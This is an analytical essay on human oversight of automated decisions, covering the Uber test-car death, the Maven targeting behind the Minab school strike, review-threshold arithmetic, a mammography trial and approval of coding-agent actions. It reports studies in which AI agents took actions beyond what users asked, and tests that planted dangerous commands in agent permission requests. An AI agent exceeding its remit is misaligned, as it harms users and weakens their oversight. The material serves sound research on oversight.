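The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was a little over 100 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer avoid it within the system's braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation and to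 rely on the driver instead. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the collision. They ruled out tiredness, intoxication and inexperience as factors.

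The driver could see the road clearly without relying on the software, and she had full control of the car. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, she most obviously lacked self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive. The NTSB described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. It found that Arizona's transport department also contributed by supervising the tests too weakly, as did the pedestrian by crossing where she did.

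Less than five months earlier, Uber had made the driver's job harder by reducing the number of people in each test car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reports that some competitors kept two, and that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. A second person might have noticed that the driver was looking down. A manager might have noticed too, because a camera inside the car was recording the driver.

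After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during self-driving and changed its own software. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. If this is right, better software and a working backup would have protected the woman more reliably than telling the driver to pay attention.

### Maven and the school in Minab

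The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources to help military staff identify and prioritise targets. US forces used it when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer for each, since many people can work at once and planners can choose targets well before a war. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The public figures include the targets that US forces struck but not those that reviewers rejected, so they don't show the override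 rate.

On the first morning, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. O'Connor puts the number at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

The evidence that US missiles hit the school is strong, although President Trump at first blamed Iran. US officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. Airwars says that, as of June, the US had not officially admitted harming civilians but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

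AI's role is much less certain. The main account comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who described to Bloomberg a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg story, gives more detail. US databases still listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Pentagon had cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody with that job reviewed the site. Staff used Maven to do hours of work on target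 lists in minutes, and some expected it to flag old intelligence, but it did not.

Three of CNN's sources described the warnings differently, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated alerts to recheck the old intelligence, and that personnel ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program or at a different stage. To prevent another such strike, reviewers need better information if they never saw a warning, but more time or commanders who are willing to wait if they saw one and carried on.

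The organisations involved have taken these positions:

- **Palantir** told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.
- **Anthropic** makes Claude, an AI model that, according to The Washington Institute, provided an extra layer of reasoning within Maven. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web reported in June 2026.
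- **The Pentagon** said in September that the incident was still under investigation. It had not released its findings by 26 November, although members of Congress had demanded them in July, as reported by Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

Even if Palantir is right that its software worked as designed, and Amodei is right that a human decides, it doesn't follow that anyone properly checked this target. If the database listed the target as a "military site" and the person approving the strike had only a few minutes and no other evidence, her approval would have added little scrutiny.

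People also make mistakes like this without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks having someone check the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

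*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which gives some reason to doubt that it had already made strikes safer. But the rise in deaths does not show that AI caused it, because the number and kind of strikes may have changed too.

### Time, information, authority and incentives

| Deployment | Time to review | Information beyond the system's output | Authority to intervene | Incentives |
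|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None before the system raised a debt | Payslips, if the recipient could supply them | A tribunal could cancel a debt but did not stop the scheme | The government expected to collect over $1 billion |
| Polish profiling | An interview with each person | The person's own account | Counsellors could change profiles, at least on paper | Some managers discouraged or forbade overrides |
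| Allegheny hotline | Enough to look through records | The call and the family's records | Screeners could override, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | A wrong decision could leave a child in danger or burden a family |
| Tempe test car | 5.6 seconds after detection | A view of the road | Full control of the car | Little happened on most drives, and Uber supervised its drivers poorly |
| Minab strike | Minutes for some work on target lists, according to officials | Newer imagery existed, but the main database was out of date | Staff reviewed targets before strikes | Commanders wanted a large and fast campaign |

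Of these reviewers, only the Allegheny screeners clearly had enough time, an independent source of information and authority they could use. In the other cases, having one or two of these was not enough. For example, the Tempe driver had the authority to stop the car at any moment, and the Polish counsellors could get information directly from the job seeker in front of them.

It seems especially important that reviewers have independent information. The fault in Allegheny corrupted the score but left the underlying records intact, so screeners could still get the right facts. In Minab, by the officials' account, the error was in the database itself, so a reviewer who checked the system's output against that database would have found no discrepancy.

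Incentives are harder to judge because they usually leave fewer records. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for staff to accept outputs routinely. This fits Poland well, where a counsellor risked trouble with her manager if she overrode a profile but very little if she accepted a bad one. It fits Allegheny less well, since screeners there often overrode the tool even though they sometimes had to ask a supervisor first. Perhaps they cared less about the extra step than about the chance that a child would be harmed.

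Five cases are too few to separate these causes, especially when they differ in so many other ways. They are also not a random sample. Robodebt led to a royal commission because it harmed hundreds of thousands of people, and the NTSB wrote a detailed report on Tempe because someone died. Nobody writes such a report when a safety driver brakes in time or an analyst removes a school from a target list. Collections of well-known cases therefore make human review look worse than it is on average.

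Some failures also stay hidden, which biases the sample in the other direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that technical faults like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but that organisations are rarely open about them. If the county had kept quiet, researchers would have had no evidence that its scores were wrong or that its screeners had noticed.

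## How much review is enough

The screeners in Allegheny County had time to look up a family's records before they decided. A benefits office that makes 100,000 decisions a month would need about 67 full-time reviewers, each reviewing for 150 hours a month, to spend six minutes on each decision. Most of the decisions would have been right without review. Such an office has to choose what people check.

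### Four amounts of scrutiny

The office has four basic options, which it can combine.

| What people review | What they can find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Any mistake visible in a single file, such as a misread payslip | Patterns across files, and mistakes that slip past after hundreds of correct outputs |
| Cases flagged as risky | Mistakes in the kinds of case where the system often goes wrong | Mistakes the system makes confidently, which never reach a reviewer |
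| A random sample | The overall error rate, including confident mistakes | Nearly all individual mistakes, because most files go unread |
| Overall results only | Gaps between groups and sudden changes, such as a jump in refusals | Mistakes that cancel out in the totals, and mistakes present from the start |

Reviewing flagged cases catches errors only if the right cases are flagged. Software can flag the outputs with the lowest confidence, or the office can write rules, such as sending every refusal above €5,000 to a person. Neither method reliably catches errors made with high confidence, such as reading a yearly salary as a monthly one. A random sample would include some files with these errors.

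Totals can hide many individual errors. If 500 people wrongly lose a benefit and 500 others wrongly receive it, the refusal rate does not change, and a manager who looks only at that rate will see no sign of a problem.

### When a case is worth reviewing

Whether a review does more good than harm depends on *d* and *f*, the reviewer's rates of catching errors and overturning correct outputs, and on four other quantities:

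- *p*, the probability that the system's output is wrong
- *H*, the harm done by a system error that nobody corrects
- *K*, the harm done by a wrong override
- *c*, the cost of the review

Without a review, the expected harm is *pH*. With one, the office pays *c*, the reviewer misses some errors, which costs *p*(1 − *d*)*H* on average, and she spoils some correct outputs, which costs (1 − *p*)*fK*. The review pays when the second total is smaller than the first:

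*pdH* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fK*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which a case is worth reviewing:

*p* > (*fK* + *c*) / (*dH* + *fK*)

Suppose that 2% of the office's 100,000 monthly decisions are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors in the cases she reviews (*d* = 0.5) and overturns 3% of the correct outputs (*f* = 0.03). A wrong decision does €500 of harm whether the system or the reviewer makes it, and each review takes six minutes of her time, which costs €4. The threshold for review is then an error probability of (15 + 4) / (250 + 15), or about 7.2%. An average case, with a 2% chance of error, falls well below it.

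Now suppose the office can rank cases by risk, and the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors. Those 10,000 cases contain 1,200 errors, a rate of 12%, so they are worth reviewing. The other 90,000 cases have an error rate of 0.9% and are not worth reviewing. The next table compares the options, including reviewing a random tenth.

| | No review | Every case | Riskiest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
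| Hours of review | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 100 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 2,940 | 264 | 294 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 2,000 | 3,940 | 1,664 | 2,194 |
| Net monthly benefit | €0 | −€1,370,000 | €128,000 | −€137,000 |

Reviewing everything nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions. Spending more on staff would not fix this, because most of the threshold comes from mistaken overrides and little from wages. Even if reviewers worked for nothing, the threshold would be 5.7%.

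The gain from reviewing the riskiest tenth of cases depends on how well the ranking predicts errors. That tenth must contain at least 36% of all errors for its review to break even. An office that has never measured where its errors occur cannot know whether its ranking meets that threshold.

### Changing the assumptions

The threshold changes a lot with the reviewer's skill or the harm. Each row below changes only one number.

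| Change | Threshold | What is worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | The riskiest tenth |
| The reviewer catches 80% of errors | 4.6% | The riskiest tenth |
| The reviewer catches 20% of errors | 16.5% | Neither group |
| A system error does €100 of harm | 29% | Neither group |
| A system error does €5,000 of harm | 0.8% | Every case |

The last row could describe refusals of a benefit that pays someone's rent. A wrong refusal may lead to eviction, while a wrong override only overpays someone by €500. For approvals, the harms would be reversed. An office with this imbalance should therefore review refusals much more closely than approvals, which is roughly how DWP divides the work on Universal Credit advances.

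Reviewing fewer cases also leaves time to review them better. Suppose that with 12 minutes per file, the reviewer would catch 70% of errors and overturn only 2% of correct outputs. Reviewing the riskiest tenth this way would double the cost of her time to €80,000 a month, but raise the net benefit from €128,000 to €252,000.

All these numbers are calculated with *d* and *f* fixed, but in practice both vary. A reviewer who knows that a file is high-risk will probably object more readily, which raises both. In the experiments on reviewers, catch rates varied widely with the task and the reviewer's experience, so an office needs to measure its own catch rates.

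The calculation also covers only one purpose of oversight, correcting errors. It leaves out a claimant's interest in being heard and the value of having a named person answer for the result. A claimant who objects should get a review even if her file had a low risk score. The law can require a person to be involved in a decision even when the chance of error is 0.1%. And because *H* is an average in euros, the calculation can favour a policy that leaves all the uncorrected mistakes with one small group.

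### What a random sample can establish

Random samples are the best way to find out how many errors there are, even though reviewing a random tenth was a poor way to correct them in the example. If a share *r* of the system's outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no error is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So if the office checks 300 random files and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 files without an error, the limit is 0.1%.

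The assurance a review gives depends on the number of files checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. Checking 300 files gives about the same assurance for 100,000 decisions as for a million.

The rule holds only if the checker catches every error in the sample. If she catches only half, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*. It makes sense to give her much more time than an ordinary reviewer, along with evidence from outside the file, such as the claimant's own payslips. At half an hour each, 300 files take 150 hours, a month's work for one person.

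A random sample of all decisions can easily miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose that 1,000 of the monthly decisions concern self-employed people, and that the software gets 30% of these wrong because it handles irregular income incorrectly. Those 300 mistakes would add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample of 300 files would include three self-employed people on average, and would have a 41% chance of containing none of the mistakes.

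If the office instead drew ten files from the self-employed alone, it would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A small sample is enough to find a large problem in a small group, as long as the office samples that group separately. Ruling out a small problem takes many more files, because the office needs about 300 files without mistakes from each group to show that the group's error rate is below 1%. For ten groups, it would need about 3,000 files.

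Sampling is too slow when one fault affects every case at once. The office makes about 140 decisions an hour if the system runs day and night. Suppose it normally refuses 20% of claims, and a faulty update raises this to 35%. A monthly sample might reveal the fault after tens of thousands of decisions. An automatic alarm on the refusal rate could reveal it within an hour, because the office would see about 49 refusals instead of 28, and an increase that large would almost never happen by chance.

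The alarm helps only if someone on duty can halt the system without waiting for permission. Each day spent waiting would mean about 500 extra refusals. A halt delays other claims, but the office can usually make up for a day's delay more easily than for a month of wrong refusals.

An alarm that compares this week's results with last week's won't detect a method that was wrong from the start, such as income averaging in Robodebt. Checking a small sample of cases against payslips would have exposed that error.

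### Fewer readers for mammograms

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested reduced scrutiny by randomly assigning 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the screening procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10 (7.2% of the total). Readers could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before switching on the software's marks for suspicious areas. The software also labelled about the top 1% as extra high risk. Readers were supposed to recall these women for more tests unless the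 finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They found more cancers, 338 compared with 262, and raised almost the same number of false alarms, 772 compared with 765.

Those figures could not show whether the single readers were missing cancers. To find out, the researchers had to wait two years and count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

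| | AI-guided reading | Two radiologists for every mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lower workload. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed because the upper end was just under the 20% limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The count was lower, 82 against 93, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

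The higher share of cancers found is better evidence of a benefit. However, some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of these raises the share without helping anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

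The trial supports basing the amount of review on risk because the AI ranked mammograms so well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% of mammograms with the highest score contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening detected. Mammograms with scores from 1 to 7 contained about one detected cancer per 5,000, so a second reader would have very little to find in them.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that low-risk images can safely go without human review. Human judgment also mattered in the high-risk group, where readers recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the software had labelled extra high risk. The AI both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, and the trial's results do not separate the effects of the two. An office that used software only to choose the number of reviewers might get worse results.

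Most of the 16 radiologists read over 5,000 mammograms a year, and the trial used one AI product and one make of scanner. The researchers did not record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women eligible for screening had an immigrant background, so they could not sample ethnic groups separately to look for problems in any one of them. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening. Those regions could now check for such problems if they can collect the data.

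### AI agents that ask permission

A mammogram needs one or two readings, but an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, may need a human decision every few seconds. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. For a long time they asked for permission before most of these steps, which kept the programmer in the loop throughout the task.

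Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Most single commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is weak evidence that people stop reading the requests, though better evidence exists.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One person interviewed for the study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Respondents may have overstated how careful they are.

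Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands however long the session had lasted.

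Anthropic sells the product and was using these results to justify making auto mode the default, so its choice of test deserves some caution. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer working with their company's database. The 89% is also only one of the two figures the threshold requires, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the other, which is how often the check blocks safe commands. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is large and is consistent with vigilance research.

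People also oversee agents in ways other than approving each action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents while they work, and 52.3% check the result at the end. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a similar pattern in usage data. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have moved from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening (on the loop), which may be a sensible use of their time if they notice when to step in.

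Reducing human review has its own risks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even a careful reviewer cannot see from the request.

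Asking people for fewer approvals does not guarantee that they will make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action separately. Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

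The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. This suggests that fatigue is not the only reason people approve things they shouldn't. The experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, since 18 actions may be too few for fatigue to set in.

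The threshold formula helps explain why having agents ask about every command works badly. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, checking a command takes ten seconds at €40 an hour, and the programmer wrongly refuses 3% of safe commands at a cost of €2 each. If she catches half of the dangerous commands, checking is worthwhile if a dangerous command would do more than about €340 of damage. The threshold rises to about €1,000 if she catches 17%, and to about €3,400 if she catches 5%. Each unnecessary request therefore makes later ones less useful by lowering her catch rate.

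But the programmer can't ignore the risk either, because in a session of 200 such commands, there is an 18% chance that at least one is dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also suggests checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions. Checkpoints lower *H*, so fewer actions need a person's approval. They don't help with actions such as publishing a password, where the harm is done before anyone can undo it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

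### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, helps EU institutions assess their own oversight, but it is not a test of legal compliance. Several of its recommendations correspond to quantities in the calculation above, and the numbers help to show where those recommendations need more detail.

The EDPS recommends checking a fixed share of decision logs and gives 10% as an example. A fixed share is the wrong measure for estimating an error rate. The office with 100,000 decisions would check 10,000 files, far more than it needs to estimate its overall error rate. A small agency with 200 decisions would check only 20, and even if it found no errors in them, its error rate could still be about 14%. The EDPS sensibly wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes, but it does not mention separate samples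 for small groups of people, which would often reveal more.

**Workload limits.** Reviewers should have a maximum number of cases per shift, no other tasks while they review, and "cool-down" periods if their decisions are high-stakes or distressing. Anthropic's results support a limit, though they come from a different kind of work. But a limit creates a backlog unless the office hires more reviewers or reviews fewer cases. Choosing cases by risk makes the limit workable. In the example, it reduces the work from 67 full-time reviewers to about seven.

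**Planted anomalies.** The EDPS recommends regularly inserting simulated errors and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. This gives a rough estimate of *d*. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 planted errors, her true rate is probably between about 36% and 64%. The suggested performance indicators include the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, but not *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn. This is a serious omission because *f* accounted for most of the threshold in the example. A reviewer who knows that her manager counts only the planted errors she catches also has an incentive to object more often. The office could measure *f* by planting correct files too, or by having someone else re-examine a sample of overrides.

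Reviewers should be able to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority. It is the right power for dealing with a faulty update, but the checklist includes no automatic alarm on overall results. A reviewer who sees 60 files a day may be slow to notice that refusals have risen, particularly if she sees only flagged cases.

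The EDPS wants more than one person to independently check each decision that has legal effects or a high impact. The effect of this depends on how disagreements are resolved. Suppose two reviewers like the one in the example work separately and make unrelated mistakes. If either can overturn an output, together they catch 75% of errors but overturn 5.9% of correct outputs. If both must agree, they catch only 25% of errors but overturn fewer than one correct output in 1,000. The EDPS recommends a tie-breaking procedure. Sending only the disagreements to a third person could improve on both rules. In practice, the two reviewers see the same output and the same file, so they will often make the same mistake.

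The EDPS also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention has a flawed design and should stay out of use until someone fixes it. This is in some tension with the formula, which makes review most worthwhile where the system is most often wrong. Whether the warning applies depends largely on what counts as frequent. Reviewers in the example would change 8.6% of the outputs in the riskiest tenth, which is only 0.9% of all decisions. The office might reasonably keep using the system for the other 90,000 cases and have its staff decide the risky 10,000 without seeing the software's answer first.

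## The argument that society is running an uncontrolled experiment

The benefits office needs to know how often its system is wrong before it can decide how much to review, but it can measure this reliably only once the system is deciding real claims. Critics of automation see a wider problem in this, because organisations learn what their systems do by using them on the public, without the safeguards a researcher would need to test a new drug on the same people.

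### From engineering ethics to "guinea pigs"

The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. Engineers cannot foresee everything a new product will do, so Martin and Schinzinger argued that the people exposed to its risks should give informed consent, as patients do in a medical trial. In 1994 the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote of "society as a laboratory". They were mainly interested in how hard it is to predict a technology's risks before people use it.

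The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel traces this history and develops the idea furthest in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to easily judge its benefits and risks. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. For example, engineers have run nuclear power stations for over fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging how to store the waste for 10,000 years.

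This argument draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that they can hardly change it. Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better prediction. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust it.

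He doubts that informed consent can make such an experiment acceptable. A nuclear meltdown would affect a whole region, and if everyone there had to consent, one person could block a power station however much the others would gain. People also can't give informed consent to unknown risks. He therefore adapts 16 conditions from codes for medical research on people.

| Principle | What van de Poel asks for |
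|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. Monitor the effects while respecting privacy. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. Contain the risks, scale up deliberately, avoid getting locked in, and do not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises. |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits. Make clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment. |
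| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Let the people affected influence the experiment and withdraw from it. |
| Justice | Protect vulnerable people, exclude them or make sure that they particularly benefit. Share risks and benefits fairly. Make harm reversible, or compensate for it. |

Linnet Taylor applies the comparison to AI in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Bioethicists wrote rules for medical research after the Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service studied men with syphilis for four decades. Nobody applies similar checks to software tests. Her examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and a programme in which mobile companies offered their African customers to firms that wanted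 to test financial products.

Taylor blames this partly on "continual beta", the habit of releasing unfinished software and improving it by watching people use it. She calls generative AI an extreme case of this unregulated experimentation, with no formal way of considering its potential harms. She also objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI's safety even though they are the experiment's subjects. Human reviewers blamed for software they cannot control are in a similar position.

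Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, said in a lecture in Berlin on 6 November 2026 that "we are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" run by a dozen people. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, he pointed out that aviation, construction and drug companies must demonstrate safety to independent evaluators, while AI companies still do much of the evaluation of their own systems.

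Bengio was speaking mainly about the most advanced AI models. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that in September he had called for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons. A model that flags benefit claims does not raise the same fears, although the people whose claims it flags have no more say in its use.

### The argument in premises

These authors emphasise different things, but their argument has roughly this form:

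1. Deployment exposes many people to effects that nobody can know beforehand.
2. This is acceptable only if someone monitors the effects, the deployment starts small, somebody can stop it, the people affected consent, and someone answers for the results.
3. Present deployments lack these safeguards.
4. Institutions move too slowly to supply them.
5. Deployers therefore owe the public closer scrutiny or slower deployment.

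The conclusion also depends on the unlisted assumption that scrutiny or delay would do less harm than carrying on. Economists who have modelled the choice disagree about when that is true.

### Whether the effects are unknowable

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work before those products make much difference. Electricity hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories and reorganise their staff before they could benefit from it.

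Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for AI come from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. If they are right, institutions have time to learn about new systems before most people are exposed to them.

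The evidence from 2026 supports the argument only in part. The FDA's list of medical devices that use AI grew steadily but not explosively, by about 11% in a year. The number of AI uses reported by US federal agencies more than doubled, though fuller reporting explains some of the increase. The clearest support comes from the war with Iran, where US forces reportedly had a large language model inside the software that helped them choose targets. This put a technology only a few years old to one of its most serious possible uses.

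Hours of use are also a poor measure of how many people a system affects. A single department, DWP, chose to adopt a fraud model that profiled about a million people in one year, none of whom had chosen to use AI. Hiring software similarly affects every applicant, even if only one recruiter uses it.

Automated systems therefore often reach many people. It is less clear that their effects are unknowable, because critics sometimes assume that an effect nobody noticed could not have been noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a US medical software company, meant to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point the doctor no longer needed a warning. This mistake was hard to catch in a complex model, but better testing could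 have revealed it.

Robodebt's errors were easier still to foresee, since simple arithmetic shows that averaging fails for people whose earnings vary. Even Bengio wrote in October that AI researchers had predicted, years or decades earlier, most of the harms now appearing (Bengio, 2026). If he is right, many deployers are ignoring what other people already know rather than conducting experiments, which is arguably worse.

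The premise is strongest for effects that depend on how people respond to a system over time. A hospital can quickly test whether software reads scans correctly, but it takes longer to find out whether doctors who train with the software will learn to read scans without it. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) gives an example from education in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. AI may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from working, but it may later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A laboratory test could find the immediate effect and miss what happens once schools have adapted.

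### Whether every new product is an experiment

If every product with unknown effects needed all the safeguards in the second premise, hardly anything new would reach the public. Even a new kettle might have an unknown fault. Van de Poel excludes the kettle because people have long experience with kettles and know how they go wrong. But he admits the line is hard to draw, and software makes it harder. A benefits calculator that has worked for ten years may become experimental as soon as its provider adds a language model.

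His claim is also weaker than the premise. He treats his conditions as moral obligations that stronger reasons can override, not as a checklist. A hospital in an epidemic might reasonably use a promising tool before testing is complete. The premise should therefore not include the word "only". A deployer that cannot meet a condition owes people a good reason, and a stronger one if more people are at risk or the harm is harder to undo.

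Fraud detection shows why some conditions for ethical experiments have to be relaxed. If claimants could withdraw from DWP's checks, the dishonest ones would do so first. Individual consent would not mean much either, because a person who needs money for rent cannot freely refuse the state's terms. Approval by an elected body is a more realistic safeguard. But legislators can approve a system only if they know what it does, and DWP withholds both its model's training data and the scale of the model's use.

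The comparison with experiments is also weak because nobody stands outside a benefits system as an experimenter stands outside a laboratory experiment. The experimenter controls the conditions and leaves the set-up alone while the experiment runs, so that she knows what she has tested. Claimants, reviewers, managers and judges are all parts of a benefits system, and any of them may change how it works. Polish job counsellors could choose answers that produced the profile they wanted. DWP's reviewers work within its fraud controls, but DWP also uses their refusals to judge whether its model is right.

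Calling a deployment an experiment can suggest more control than anyone could have. An operator may go on strike, or a manager may discourage overrides, and no research plan can rule this out. A provider that changes its software every month may not know which version produced the results. Rules written for medical trials need some adjustment to fit such cases.

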